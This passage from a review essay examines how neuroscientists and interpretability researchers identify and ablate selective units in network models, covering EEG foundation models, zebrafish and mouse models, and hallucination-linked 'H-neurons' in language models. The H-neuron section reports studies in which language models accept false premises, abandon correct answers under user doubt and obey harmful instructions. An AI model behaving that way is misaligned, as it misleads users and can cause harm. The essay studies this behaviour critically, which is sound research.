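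*Discovering Mechanistic Models of Neural Activity* (Lueckmann, Jain and Januszewski, 2026) showed that this problem can arise in practice. The researchers used a simulated zebrafish that turns and swims in response to moving stripes, with a circuit of 36 neurons whose wiring they knew exactly. A language model wrote and refined hundreds of programs to predict the neurons' activity from their past activity and the visual input. On new data from the three stimulus conditions used in training, the best program's error was almost ten times smaller than that of standard forecasting methods, but its predictions were much worse on a fourth condition.

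The program also had the wrong wiring. In the simulated fish, neurons in a region called the late pretectum get their direction selectivity from the early pretectum. In the program, the late neurons depended mainly on one another, through connections that don't exist in the fish.

The researchers then repeated the search with a list of which connections exist, but not how strong they are or whether they excite or inhibit. The best program now recovered the connections' signs and relative strengths. Its error in estimating how neurons influence one another was more than 30 times smaller, partly because the list itself ruled out false connections. Real recordings are harder because they are noisy and leave out most of the neurons that matter.

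A network can also represent a hidden variable accurately but have the wrong rule for how it changes. In *Retracing Hodgkin and Huxley*, Zang, Hao and Cai (2026) trained networks on the simulated current and voltage of a single neuron, whose hidden variables were the states of its ion channels. In one type of experiment, the network's internal state and the voltage together explained more than 99% of the variance in the fastest channel variable. Voltage alone explained 97.6%, so the internal state added little. The rate of change implied by the network also disagreed with the true equations.

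Realistic tuning at the output also appears in TRIBE v2, which uses video, sound and text to predict brain-scan activity at about 20,000 points on the human cortex. Bladon and Bent (2026), in *Feature Visualization Recovers Known Cortical Selectivity from TRIBE v2*, adjusted images step by step to maximise the predicted activity of one brain region at a time. The images for V1 contained small oriented edges, and those for a region that responds to faces contained eyes, noses and mouths. They reasonably take this as evidence that the model has learned what excites each region, which prediction accuracy alone would not show.

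However, the model predicted a response to the best image for the face region about four times as large as its predicted response to a photograph of a face. Either the real region would respond much more strongly to this strange picture than to a face, or the model detects faces partly through features that the brain doesn't use. Scanning people while they look at the pictures would help settle which is true.

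Serre and Pavlick (2025), in *From Prediction to Understanding*, draw a similar conclusion about the mouse model. Its weights contain some information about each recorded neuron's type, shape and connections, but Serre and Pavlick argue that this does not reveal how the cortex computes. They compare such models to Ptolemy's epicycles, which predicted the motion of the planets well but were based on a false theory.

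### Erasing measurements from EEG models

If we only want to know how the model works, we can intervene on it directly. *What Do EEG Foundation Models Capture from Human Brain Signals?* does this on a large scale, for three models called CSBrain, CBraMod and LaBraM. It covers five clinical tasks: detecting depression, detecting mental stress, identifying stages of sleep, classifying seizure-related recordings and detecting seizures. The researchers compiled 63 measurements that EEG specialists already use, such as the power of alpha waves or the synchrony between electrodes. Three models, five tasks and 63 measurements make 945 combinations. For each combination, the procedure was as follows:

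1. Train a linear probe on each of the model's 12 layers to predict the measurement from 200 activity values.
2. Choose the layer where the probe works best on validation data.
3. Count the measurement as encoded if this probe explains at least 4% of its variance, clearly beats probes trained on shuffled or random targets, and passes two further checks.
4. Erase the measurement from that layer, run the rest of the network as usual, and record how much the task score drops on test data.

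The erasure replaces the layer's activity h with

h′ = h − UUᵀ(h − μ)

where μ is the average activity and the columns of U are the directions in which activity covaries with the measurement. If the measurement is a single number, U is just the list of its covariances with each unit, scaled to a length of 1. Suppose a layer has two units, whose covariances with alpha power are 3 and 4. The direction is then (0.6, 0.8). If the units are currently 2 and 1 above their averages, the part of the activity along this direction is 0.6 × 2 + 0.8 × 1 = 2. Subtracting 2 × (0.6, 0.8) leaves the units 0.8 above and 0.6 below their averages. Both units change, but neither disappears. Most of the measurements are summarised across electrodes by six numbers, so the eraser can remove up to six directions at once.

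A measurement counted as used if it was encoded and erasing it caused a drop that was both statistically significant, after correction for the 63 measurements tested, and larger than the drop from erasing the same number of random directions.

| Result | Combinations | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Encoded and used | 648 | 68.6% |
| Encoded only | 199 | 21.1% |
| Not encoded | 98 | 10.4% |

In total, the models encoded the measurement in 847 combinations (89.6%) and used it in about three quarters of these. If the test is accurate, taking a successful probe as proof of use would have been wrong about a quarter of the time.

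The threshold for encoding, 4% of the variance, is low. By the Gaussian formula, it corresponds to about 0.03 bits, less than the minimum Pospelov and colleagues set for recorded neurons. For measurements of the strength of different frequencies, though, the probes typically explained 70–85% of the variance. One of the further checks requires the best layer to beat the second-best by a small margin, which is odd because a measurement that is equally easy to read from two layers then counts as not encoded.

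### Whether the erasure removes too much

The figure of 68.6% is probably too high, because the eraser may damage the network in ways that have little to do with the measurement. The eraser is a simplified version of LEACE, a method that removes everything a linear probe could read about the measurement while changing the activity as little as possible. Unlike LEACE, the simplified version does not account for how the units covary. If it removes every direction that covaries with the measurement, a linear probe can no longer read the measurement, at least in the data used to fit the eraser. But it can change the activity more than necessary, and some of the drop in the score may come from this extra change.

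The comparison with random directions doesn't rule this out. Six random directions out of 200 contain about 3% of the variance in activity on average, whereas the directions that covary with a measurement can contain far more. Removing directions with more variance disturbs the activity more, whatever they encode. The alpha-wave edits of Cao and colleagues had the same problem.

The researchers also built erasers from shuffled measurements. This is a stricter control, because chance covariances tend to be largest along the directions in which activity varies most. They recorded the results of this control and of a check on whether a new probe could still read the measurement after the erasure, but neither affected whether a measurement counted as used.

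Some of the results look more like general damage than the loss of specific information. In LaBraM's classification of seizure-related recordings, erasing any one of five different measurements lowered the score from 0.70 to about 0.17, which is roughly what a classifier would score if it always gave the same answer. Only six measurements counted as used in CSBrain's detection of stress, but all 63 did in LaBraM's detection of seizures, so the test doesn't help much in finding out what LaBraM relies on for that task.

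Part of the reason may be that the measurements overlap. Erasing one also removes some of the information about others correlated with it, so a whole group may appear to be used even if the model depends on only one of them. When the researchers grouped strongly correlated measurements within each category, the average effect for each category hardly changed. This shows that duplicates don't inflate the averages, but it doesn't show which measurement in a group the model uses.

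The significance test resampled segments of EEG instead of people. Segments from the same person are not independent, so this can make small drops look more reliable than they are.

The researchers also tested a simple classifier given only the measurements that the models appeared to use. It recovered 79% of the models' advantage over a classifier given random numbers, with about 99% recovered for depression and 56% for stress. The measurements therefore contain much of the information needed for the tasks, but the classifier may reach the same answers in a different way from the models. For depression, the strength of five frequency bands was enough for a score of 0.981, compared with 0.984 to 0.998 for the foundation models. For seizure-related recordings, the same five bands scored 0.693, while the measurements that the models appeared to use scored 0.597 to 0.630.

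A more basic limit for anyone searching for selective units is that the eraser removes directions, each of which can involve all 200 units. The ablations in POYO+ also removed combinations of units. However, the eraser could still help researchers find candidate units. In the two-unit example, the units' shares of the erased direction are 0.36 and 0.64, the squares of 0.6 and 0.8. Researchers could ablate the units with the largest shares and measure how much of the original drop this reproduces. If a few units account for most of the drop, searching for single units in these models would be worthwhile.

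### Searching for behaviour in a zebrafish model

Fatehmanesh Vegas, Gornet and colleagues (2025), in *A Sensing Whole Brain Zebrafish Foundation Model for Neuron Dynamics and Behavior*, built a model of the whole larval zebrafish brain. They don't report searching it for neurons that predict behaviour, though a whole-brain model would be a natural place to look. The model receives each recorded neuron's position and estimated probability of firing, along with what the fish sees, and predicts the probability of firing at the next time step. A separate network predicts the fish's behaviour from about 1.3 seconds of brain activity. In the one fish held out for testing, the predicted and real behaviour had an average correlation of 0.42.

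The researchers started from a target behaviour instead of ranking neurons. They used gradient descent to adjust the neurons' activity until the behaviour network predicted that target. Random activity patterns led to only a small range of predicted behaviours, while the optimised patterns led to a much wider range, including some that were rare in the recordings.

This shows that the behaviour network responds to specific patterns, but not that a fish would respond to them. The researchers did not test the patterns in live fish, and a real brain may never produce them. As with the pictures for the face region, gradient descent can find inputs that work only because of quirks in the network. A correlation of 0.42 also leaves most of the variation in behaviour unexplained.

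The same gradients could be used to rank neurons, because they estimate how much the predicted behaviour would change if one neuron fired slightly more. But the behaviour network averages over all the neurons before it makes a prediction. In a recording of 100,000 neurons, each contributes only 1/100,000 of that average, so removing any one of them would hardly change the prediction. Ranking groups of neurons, such as those in one brain region, would make more sense. The model uses each neuron's position, so one could compare the rankings of regions between fish.

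### The model's use and the brain's use

Even a perfect ablation inside a model shows only what the model relies on. POYO+, for example, predicts running speed from recordings of the visual cortex. If removing ten of its units ruined these predictions, that would be good evidence that POYO+ uses those units to predict running. It would not show that a mouse needs its visual cortex to run, because signals about running reach the visual cortex from other parts of the brain. *What Do EEG Foundation Models Capture from Human Brain Signals?* likewise warns that its evidence of what models use does not imply a biological mechanism.

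The opposite mistake is to assume that the brain doesn't need whatever a model can do without. Xie (2026), in *Better Behavioral Prediction, More Faithful Model Ablations?*, tested this assumption with simulated players whose decision rule was known. In one task, each player chose among four options 200 times as the rewards drifted. In the most informative condition, the players' preferences depended only on the rewards they had received, but one choice in ten was random.

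Xie trained a small recurrent network (a GRU), a transformer and the language model LLaMA to predict a player's next choice from that player's past choices and rewards. Xie then tested each one on one player's choices paired with another player's rewards, and gave the true decision rule the same mismatched histories for comparison. The table converts the average errors into the typical probability (a geometric mean) that each predictor gave to the player's actual choice. Guessing would give 25%.

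| Predictor | With the player's own rewards | With another player's rewards |
|---|---|---|
| True decision rule | 70% | 9% |
| LLaMA | 68% | 56% |
| GRU | 66% | 42% |
| Transformer | 63% | 58% |

LLaMA predicted the choices almost as well as the true rule, but giving it the wrong rewards reduced its accuracy far less, from 68% to 56%. The players' choices depended only on rewards, yet this drop alone could suggest that rewards mattered little to them. The networks could still predict choices without the correct rewards because past choices also show which options have been well rewarded. When Xie trained LLaMA on choices alone, it still reached 62%.

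The least accurate predictor reacted most like the true rule. It was a simple reinforcement-learning model, which keeps a running estimate of each option's value, and its accuracy was only 57%. Xie measured how far each predictor's reaction differed from the true rule's by comparing their changes in probability for each option, adding up the absolute differences and halving the sum. The difference was 0.407 for the simple model and between 0.501 and 0.592 for the networks.

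This trade-off is not general. The simple model had an advantage in the first task because it learns values in much the same way as the simulated players. In a second task, where players searched a grid for rewards, LLaMA both predicted better than the simple model and reacted more faithfully. A model's predictive accuracy is therefore a poor guide to whether its response to an ablation will match the real system's.

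Xie replaced inputs instead of ablating units, and the data came from simulated players, not brains. But the mismatch arose because the same information was available from several sources, which is also very common in brain recordings. For example, a network could predict running mainly from neurons that follow pupil size. Its predictions might then barely change when the neurons that control running are removed from its input, even if the mouse could not run without them.

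To learn what the brain uses, researchers must intervene on it. Lueckmann and colleagues recommend judging models by how well they predict the results of such interventions, or responses to new kinds of stimuli, instead of by their accuracy on familiar data. For a model that decodes running from neural activity, one could remove a group of neurons from the input, silence the same neurons in the animal, and compare the effects on predicted and actual running. The two interventions are not quite equivalent, because silencing neurons also changes the activity of the neurons they connect to, while removing them from the input leaves the rest of the recording unchanged. The comparison is also possible only for recorded neurons, because the model's hidden units have no corresponding cells to silence.

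## Neurons that predict a model's own behaviour: the case of hallucination

A few units can sometimes predict what a network will do. These units may not produce the behaviour, and other units might also have predicted it. Researchers have studied both possibilities in language models that hallucinate, or state plausible falsehoods.

A hallucination is a language model's own output, so researchers can change a unit in the model and see whether the false answer changes. POYO+, by contrast, only predicts a mouse's running from a recording, so changing one of its units cannot affect how the mouse runs. The search for predictive units follows the same logic in both cases, with true and false answers in place of running and stillness. It is also open to the same mistakes. For example, a unit may predict false answers only because it responds to obscure names.

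### How the H-Neurons search works

Gao, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *H-Neurons*, searched six language models with 4 to 70 billion parameters for units that predict hallucination. (This is a different Gao from the one whose team built an autoencoder for GPT-4.) They examined the units inside the MLP layers, just after the nonlinear step, as follows:

1. Ask the model general-knowledge questions from a collection called TriviaQA, ten times each. Keep 1,000 questions that it always answers correctly and 1,000 that it always answers falsely, without ever declining to answer.
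2. Have GPT-4o mark the words that contain the answer itself, as opposed to filler such as "The answer is".
3. Measure each unit's contribution at every token, and average it separately over the answer and the filler.
4. Train a sparse classifier, a logistic regression with an L1 penalty, to tell the answer words of false responses from everything else.
5. Keep the units with positive weights, and call them H-neurons.

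The measure of contribution, called CETT, is

CETT = |z| ‖w‖ / ‖h‖

where z is the unit's activity, w is its list of outgoing weights, h is the output of the whole layer, and ‖ ‖ denotes the length of a vector. If a unit's activity is 0.5, its outgoing weights have length 2 and the layer's output has length 20, its CETT is 0.05. This measures the size of a unit's contribution but not its effect on the answer. A unit that pushes the model towards the truth can score as highly as one that pushes it towards a falsehood.

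The classifier selected very few units. In Llama-3.1-8B, it selected about nine of the 458,752 units of this kind, or 0.002%. The table compares the accuracy of classifiers trained on the selected units with the accuracy of classifiers trained on the same number of random units. Guessing would give 50%. The last two columns cover questions about things that don't exist, so any confident answer is false.

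| Model | Share of units selected | TriviaQA, selected | TriviaQA, random | Invented things, selected | Invented things, random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 0.035% | 78.4% | 61.7% | 91.1% | 80.9% |
| Mistral-Small-24B | 0.001% | 81.0% | 61.1% | 86.6% | 57.4% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 0.010% | 76.9% | 62.0% | 71.9% | 56.9% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 0.018% | 83.6% | 65.2% | 95.9% | 58.2% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.002% | 70.1% | 56.1% | 43.1% | 50.6% |
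| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.001% | 82.7% | 68.4% | 96.7% | 69.6% |

Classifiers using the selected units beat those using random units by 14 to 20 percentage points on TriviaQA, and also did better on biomedical questions. The exception was Llama-3.1-8B, whose classifier did worse than guessing on questions about invented things. The classifiers also worked on the models as they were before instruction tuning, the training that turns a text predictor into an assistant, so the units probably became linked to hallucination during pretraining.

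The timing of the measurement makes causation harder to establish. By the second word of a false answer, the model has already written the first, so a unit measured then may be responding to the falsehood instead of helping to produce it.

### The link to over-compliance

To test whether the H-neurons play a causal role, Gao and colleagues multiplied their activity by factors from 0 to 3 and measured "over-compliance", a tendency to put satisfying the user ahead of truth or safety. In four tests, they recorded how often a model accepted a false premise in a question, adopted false information from the prompt, abandoned a correct answer when the user doubted it, and obeyed harmful instructions.

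Compliance generally rose with the factor in all four tests, and more steeply in the three smaller models than in the three larger ones. There were exceptions, such as Gemma-3-4B, whose tendency to abandon correct answers first rose and then fell. Gao and colleagues conclude that H-neurons encode a general tendency to comply, and that a model hallucinates partly because the user expects an answer.

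The experiment doesn't fully support that conclusion. None of the four tests measures how often the model gives false answers to ordinary questions. In the test with false information, the prompt asked the model to answer from that information, so a higher score may just mean that the model followed its instructions better. Gao and colleagues also don't describe scaling random units for comparison, and tripling the activity of other units might have had similar effects.

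Gao and colleagues chose the L1 penalty strength that maximised the sum of the classifier's accuracy and the model's TriviaQA score with the H-neurons suppressed. This favours sets of units that the model can lose without getting worse at TriviaQA, so good performance after suppression is not independent evidence that the model can do without them. They also say that simply suppressing or amplifying the units isn't enough for effective control.

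### Testing the units in other domains

Vaddi and Vaddi (2026), in *Do Hallucination Neurons Generalize?*, tested whether the same neurons predict errors in different domains. They used five models with 3 to 8 billion parameters and 1,000 questions in each of six domains: general knowledge, law, finance, science, morality and computer code. They trained a sparse classifier in each domain and tested it in all six. They measured AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen false answer gets a higher score than a randomly chosen true one, which is 0.5 for guessing. AUROC averaged 0.783 in the domain a classifier was trained on and 0.563 in the other domains.

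The domains differ in format as well as in subject, which makes this result harder to interpret. Only the general-knowledge questions called for a free-form answer. In the other domains, the model chose among fixed options, such as whether or not a piece of code had a security flaw, so "hallucination" meant choosing the wrong option. Transfer was best between law and science, with an AUROC of about 0.7. Vaddi and Vaddi suggest that this is because both require structured logical reasoning, but they were also the only domains with four or five options.

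The worst transfer was from code to morality in one model, with an AUROC of 0.21, far below the 0.5 expected from guessing. Both are two-option tasks, so the classifier may have learned which option the model was about to choose instead of whether the choice was wrong. If most errors were "yes" in one domain and "no" in the other, such a classifier would do worse than chance when transferred.

Vaddi and Vaddi also scaled the selected units in three of the models, using 200 new questions per domain. Setting the units to zero raised the hallucination rate by 0.0019 (p = 0.316), or about seven extra false answers in 3,600. Tripling their activity lowered the rate by 0.0006, and scaling random units had no effect either. Vaddi and Vaddi conclude that H-neurons are reliable markers of hallucination but not sufficient to control it, at least in such small numbers.

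### A replication with fewer units

*Hallucination Neurons and Where to Find Them* (Cavus, Sabu et al., 2026) repeated the search in Gemma 3 4B and MedGemma 4B, a related medical model, using free-answer questions from TriviaQA, BioASQ (biomedical) and NQ-Open (web searches). The classifiers selected only 2 to 9 of 348,160 units but predicted false answers with an AUROC of 0.61 to 0.97. In Gemma, classifiers trained on one question set and tested on another performed above chance in all six pairings, with AUROCs of 0.63 to 0.87. This supports the suspicion that format caused some of the failures in the six-domain study.

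They then set the selected units to zero, or doubled their activity, and measured how many questions the models answered correctly:

| Condition | Gemma, TriviaQA (9 units) | MedGemma, BioASQ (7 units) |
|---|---|---|
| Unmodified | 49.6% | 48.6% |
| Selected units set to zero | 47.2% | 47.7% |
| Selected units doubled | 49.0% | 46.7% |
| Random units from the same layers | 48.2% | 50.4% |

Setting the selected units to zero caused a statistically significant drop in both cases (p < 0.001 and p = 0.026). Cavus and colleagues take this to confirm that the units have a causal effect beyond that of random ones. However, these tests compare the suppressed model with the unmodified one, and Gemma lost 1.4 points when random units were set to zero, compared with 2.4 for the selected units.

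The drop in accuracy is also surprising, because if the units cause falsehoods, suppressing them should make a model more accurate. One possible explanation is that Cavus and colleagues counted refusals as wrong answers. Suppose a model gives 50 true and 50 false answers, and suppression turns two of the true answers and ten of the false ones into "I don't know". Accuracy then falls from 50% to 48%, even though the number of falsehoods falls from 50 to 40. Alternatively, suppression may have slightly damaged the models in general, which the researchers say they did not rule out.

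### How far the findings conflict

All three studies found that small sets of units predict false answers. Their interventions are harder to compare, because each measured a different outcome:

| Study | Models changed | Units changed | Outcome | Effect of suppression |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues | Six, 4–70 billion parameters | 0.001–0.035% | Compliance in four tests | Generally fell |
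| Vaddi and Vaddi | Three, 3–8 billion | Under 0.1% | False answers in six domains | No detectable change |
| Cavus and colleagues | Two, 4 billion | 7 or 9 units | Correct answers, with refusals counted as wrong | Fell by 0.9 to 2.4 points |

The outcomes measured are more likely than the choice of models to be the main reason for the different results. Gao et al. and Vaddi and Vaddi both intervened on Mistral-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, and Gemma 3 4B appears in two of the studies. H-neurons could influence whether a model goes along with a request, or whether it answers at all, without influencing which of five options it chooses. To test this, one could scale the same units in the same model, count true answers, false answers and refusals separately, and repeat the procedure with random units.

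There is some evidence that a different set of units affects factual accuracy. In *Where Fake Citations Are Made*, Chen, Quan and colleagues (2026) had Qwen2.5-32B list academic references from memory. They selected between 30 and 224 of the model's 1.77 million units for each part of a reference, such as the title or the author list. Suppressing the title units raised the share of correct titles from 76.3% to 82.8%, and suppressing the author units raised the share of correct author lists from 17.5% to 23.7%. Multiplying the title units' activity by four cut the share of correct titles to 4.7%. Removing the same number of random units made every part less accurate.

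The improvements are small, and each condition involved about 100 references. Suppressing the year and venue units made those parts of the reference less accurate. Across all five parts, the advantage over removing random units was not quite significant (p = 0.062). It is also unclear how specific the units are, because suppressing the year units raised author accuracy to 23.2%, almost as much as suppressing the author units did. The collapse of titles under amplification is more striking, but a network may produce nonsense when any units are pushed far outside their usual range, whatever those units normally do.

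Vankadaru, Matthews and colleagues (2026), in *Readable but Not Controllable*, tested four models on four sets of medical questions and found no reliable improvement. Changing the selected units shifted the models' output by 0.012 on average, compared with 0.008 for random units, and the 95% confidence interval for the difference ran from −0.0002 to 0.0096. None of the 16 comparisons was significant after correction for multiple tests. Some comparisons included fewer than 50 false answers, so they could easily have missed a modest effect.

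The evidence that H-neurons cause false answers is weak. The evidence that they cause over-compliance is somewhat better, but that result still needs a comparison with random units.

### Why a sparse classifier picks one unit from a cluster

Even if changing the selected units did change a model's answers, changing other units might have worked equally well. An L1 penalty grows with the total size of a classifier's weights, so the classifier rarely uses a second unit that carries the same information as the first.

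Suppose units A and B have a correlation of 0.99. In one sample of questions, A correlates with hallucination at 0.50 and B at 0.49. For simplicity, take a linear regression on standardised activity, with a penalty of 0.10. The regression gives A a weight of 0.50 − 0.10 = 0.40. After accounting for A, B's remaining correlation with hallucination is 0.49 − 0.99 × 0.40 = 0.094. This is less than the penalty, so B gets a weight of exactly zero.

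In another sample, B might have the 0.50 and A the 0.49. B then gets the weight of 0.40 and A gets zero. The two analyses select entirely different units, although their predictions are almost identical. An L2 penalty is based on squared weights, so it is smaller when the weight is split between the two units. At the same strength, it gives A a weight of 0.28 and B 0.19 in the first sample.

Cavus and colleagues checked for this problem in Gemma and found that 19 of the 22 units selected across the three question sets had an absolute correlation above 0.7 with at least one unselected unit. They also repeated the selection on resampled data and measured the Jaccard overlap, which is the number of units in both sets divided by the number in either. It averaged between 0.45 and 0.69. At an overlap of 0.45, two sets of ten share about six units. When they replaced the L1 penalty with an L2 penalty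 and took the same number of top-ranked units, at most a quarter of the original units remained.

However, the selected units are not arbitrary. The sets for TriviaQA and BioASQ shared four units, whereas two random sets of that size would almost never share even one. The sets for BioASQ and NQ-Open shared none, but the classifier trained on NQ-Open still predicted false answers on BioASQ with an AUROC of 0.81, so different units can evidently carry much the same information.

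Comparisons with random units suggest the same. Derogar Odolou, Nazari and Salehi (2026), in *NeuroActiSep*, ranked units by how much their contribution differed between true and false answers. They measured activity at the end of the prompt, before the model began its answer, so the units could not have been responding to a false answer. With thousands of units, random sets predicted hallucination slightly better than the top-ranked ones in all three models tested, perhaps because many top-ranked units carry similar information. With sets of 4 to 256 units, the top-ranked ones predicted better than random ones on TriviaQA in every model, though less consistently on another set of questions. Vankadaru and colleagues similarly found that selection helped mainly below about 50 units and made little difference by about 300.

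A selected set of neurons is therefore better seen as a compact way to read the signal than as the place where the model stores it. The same caution applies to brain data, where the activity of many neurons rises and falls together with an animal's alertness. Two laboratories could run a sparse probe for running speed on the same neural foundation model and publish different lists of "running units" because they used different recordings.

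One remedy is the elastic net, which combines the two penalties. *Analyzing Individual Neurons in Pre-trained Language Models* (2020) used it because units work in groups. Chen and colleagues used a mixture of 80% L1 and 20% L2. In the example, that mixture at the same total strength keeps both units, with weights of 0.37 for A and 0.04 for B.

Chen and colleagues also repeated the selection on 20 random halves of the data and kept only units selected in more than 60% of the runs. This stability selection removes units chosen by chance, but on its own it can also remove important ones. If the correlated units A and B are each selected in half the runs under a pure L1 penalty, neither is kept, and the final list misses the signal they share. Grouping correlated units first and reporting how often each group is selected would be more informative.

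### Good probes and good rankings

Researchers often judge a ranking of units by training a probe on the top few and measuring its accuracy. Antverg and Belinkov (2021), in *On the Pitfalls of Analyzing Individual Neurons in Language Models*, showed that this confuses the quality of the ranking with the quality of the probe. They studied how a multilingual version of the language model BERT represents grammar, such as tense and gender, in the 768 units that describe each word. They compared three rankings:

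- **Linear** ranks units by the size of their weights in a linear probe.
- **Gaussian** adds units one at a time, choosing whichever most improves a probe that assumes bell-shaped activity.
- **Probeless** uses no probe, and ranks units by how much their average activity differs between, say, masculine and feminine words.

Antverg and Belinkov then tested each ranking with both the linear and the Gaussian probe. Each probe sometimes did better with units in random or even reversed order than the other probe did with its own best units. Part of the Gaussian probe's success came from memorising which words belonged to which class, which is not evidence about the units. A fair comparison of rankings therefore has to use the same probe for all of them.

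They also asked which ranking finds units that the model uses. Setting the top 50 units for Spanish gender to zero in an early layer made only 1% of the model's word predictions wrong. Shifting the same units from the average for one gender towards the average for the other made 49% wrong. In 37% of all predictions, the model produced the right word with the wrong gender, the error one would expect if the units carry gender. In most cases, Probeless produced more of these errors than the other rankings, and with fewer units, although it usually did worse in the probing tests.

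This test favoured Probeless, though. The intervention moved each unit in proportion to the difference between its two averages, and Probeless ranks units by that same difference, so it selected the units that the intervention would move furthest. The shifts were also large, up to eight times the difference for the top-ranked unit.

In more recent language models too, the unit whose activity is most informative about the task can differ from the unit that most affects the answer. In *Where Do LLMs Retrieve Network Information?*, Kadir, Hossain and colleagues (2026) had five models copy a website's name or numerical address from the prompt. They first found the attention heads that mattered for the task, then ranked the units within them in two ways. One ranking used the mutual information between a unit's activity, divided into eight bins, and whether the prompt asked for an address or posed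 an arithmetic question. The other used how much ablating the unit affected the model's answer. The two rankings agreed on the top unit in only one of the five models.

The contrast with arithmetic may have contributed to the disagreement, because it was easy enough for many units to separate the two kinds of prompt. A harder test would use a contrasting prompt with the same address but a different question about it.

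## What removing units can and cannot show

All three views of selective units rely on ablation, yet the same unit can look essential in one ablation experiment and useless in another. The result depends on what researchers replace the unit with, how many units they change at once, which output they measure, what they compare it with, and how later parts of the network respond.

### Zero, mean or swapped activity

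Suppose a unit's activity is 6 when a mouse runs and 4 when it is still. Setting the unit to zero changes its activity by 6 or 4, although the two states differ by only 2. If later layers never receive a zero from this unit in normal use, the output may change because zero is abnormal, whatever the unit encodes. Setting the unit to its mean of 5 removes the difference between running and stillness and changes little else. Swapping the two values keeps the unit's activity at normal levels but gives later layers the wrong information about whether the mouse is running.

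Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, put all these operations on one scale. They start with two inputs that differ in one respect, such as a true statement and a false one. If a unit's activity is a for the original input and a′ for its partner, with an average of m, then fixing the unit at the value v gives a dose of

λ = 2(m − v) / (a′ − a)

A dose of 1 leaves the unit unchanged, 0 removes the difference between the two inputs, and −1 swaps its activity between them. For the unit above, setting it to zero while the mouse runs gives a dose of 2 × 5 / (4 − 6) = −5, five times as far from the midpoint as a swap. While the mouse is still, the dose is +5, so the ablation makes the signal for stillness five times stronger instead of removing it. Setting a unit to zero gives a dose of 0 if its activity is 1 for running and −1 for stillness.

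Two units can therefore differ in their zero-ablation effects only because their doses differ. Replacing a unit's activity with its mean makes the average dose close to 0 if the data are balanced, but the dose can still be large for a pair of inputs that the unit barely distinguishes. Zero is a more natural replacement for units that are silent most of the time, because later layers often receive a zero from them anyway.

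### Effects too small to measure

In a large network, the effect of ablating a single unit may be too small to measure. Mishra (2026), in *The Fragility of Reasoning-Importance Attribution for Pruning Language Models*, studied a language model with 1.5 billion parameters and 250,880 MLP units as it worked through school maths problems. Mishra measured how much removing units raised the model's loss on the words of its reasoning, where the loss is the average negative log of the probability the model assigned to each word.

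To find the smallest measurable effect, Mishra disturbed the model by about as much as rounding errors do. This changed the loss by 0.0001. The median effect of a single unit was 0.000024, about a quarter of that floor. Mishra also measured the effects separately on two halves of the data and compared the rankings:

| Units removed together | Rank correlation between the two halves |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.06 |
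| 3 | −0.37 |
| 30 | 0.37 |
| 100 | 0.78 |

Only groups of about 100 units had effects that Mishra could reproduce. Adding up the effects of removing each unit alone didn't reliably predict the effect of removing the group. Across 50 groups of 100 units, these sums predicted a fall in the loss every time, but removing the whole group raised the loss in 45 cases.

The effects of removing single units do not add up to the effect of removing the group, so either the units interact or the single measurements share a small error. Mishra attributes the mismatch to positive and negative single effects cancelling, but their sum would already include that cancellation. A shared error of −0.00002 per unit, a fifth of the floor, would add up to −0.002 over 100 units, which could make every sum negative. Mishra's gradient-based estimates for single units also failed a validation check, where their rank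 correlation with true ablation was 0.65.

The floor is specific to this measurement. Mishra averaged the loss over many words, and the results on groups come from one family of models. For narrower outputs, a single unit can matter a great deal, as in the group of units in Llama that copies names. The effects of single units may also be easier to measure in the last attention layer of POYO+, which has only 64 units. Researchers can check whether such effects are measurable by estimating the floor for their own model and output before they rank units.

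### Removing a direction instead of a unit

Removing a single unit can also have no detectable effect because other units do the same job. Oskin (2026), in *Explicit Fuzzy Logic in the Feed-Forward Layer*, built a language model with 125 million parameters in which some units perform explicit logical operations. Each computes two values between 0 and 1, A and B, and outputs either A × B ("A and B") or A × (1 − B) ("A and not B"). A few are easy to interpret. In one, A is high for very common tokens such as commas and "the", and B separates these from content words such as "Nintendo".

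Removing this unit changed the model's loss by less than 0.001. Oskin then removed the direction in the layer's output that corresponds to the unit's distinction between common tokens and content words, much as the erasure experiments on EEG models removed directions.

Removing the direction takes away what every unit contributes along it. If 100 units contribute equally, removing one leaves 99% of the signal, while removing the direction leaves none. In Oskin's model, removing the direction raised the loss 148 times as much as removing a random direction did. For another readable unit, which responds to sentence boundaries, the ratio was 228.

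Oskin concludes that activity in such a unit is good evidence that the model is using the feature at that moment, even though the model doesn't need the unit. If this is right, researchers who ablate units one at a time will systematically underestimate how important features are.

But as in the EEG experiments, the comparison with random directions may exaggerate the contrast, because a random direction usually accounts for little of the variance in activity. A fairer control would be another direction that accounts for equal variance.

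The location of the damage is better evidence. The damage was 4.2 times as concentrated at the relevant positions for the sentence-boundary direction, but only 1.6 times for the common-token direction. But even a perfectly controlled result would apply to the direction as a whole and would not show which contributing units matter most.

### The choice of output

An average over many outputs can hide a large effect on one of them, as in the dispute over image classifiers. Some outputs are also poor measures because the model can produce them without the computation researchers want to study.

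Mishra found an example of this in attention heads. A model that reasons step by step usually states its answer in the reasoning, so it can copy the final answer from there. The loss on the final answer was between 0.0001 and 0.004, and removing most heads barely changed it. Mishra ranked the heads once by their effect on the final answer and once by their effect on the reasoning, then removed the lowest 12–13% under each ranking. In the two smaller models, accuracy was 28 and 32 percentage points lower with the answer-based ranking than with the reasoning-based one. The results for two larger models were inconclusive.

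The same could happen in a model that takes in both neural activity and behaviour. If its input includes the mouse's running speed just before the moment being predicted, the model can mostly copy that speed. Ablating units that extract running speed from neural activity would then have little effect, even if the model depends on them whenever the earlier speed is hidden.

### Random controls in a study of grammar

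An ablation also needs a comparison, because removing any large set of units damages a network. In *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units*, Kryvosheieva, de Varda and colleagues (2025) searched seven language models for units that respond to 67 grammatical patterns in English. For each pattern, they used pairs of sentences, one grammatical and one not, and selected the units whose activity differed most between the two. They chose the units by activity alone, so the study is a fairly direct test of a tuning-based search.

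The researchers selected units on 500 pairs and ablated them. They then measured how often the model still gave the grammatical sentence a higher probability on 500 new pairs. The table shows the average loss of accuracy in percentage points:

| Ablation | Selected units | Random units | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% of units set to zero | 5.34 | 0.97 | 4.37 |
| 1% of units set to zero | 7.61 | 1.68 | 5.93 |
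| 5% of units set to zero | 15.17 | 12.72 | 2.45 |
| 1% of units set to a shared mean | 7.88 | 5.82 | 2.06 |

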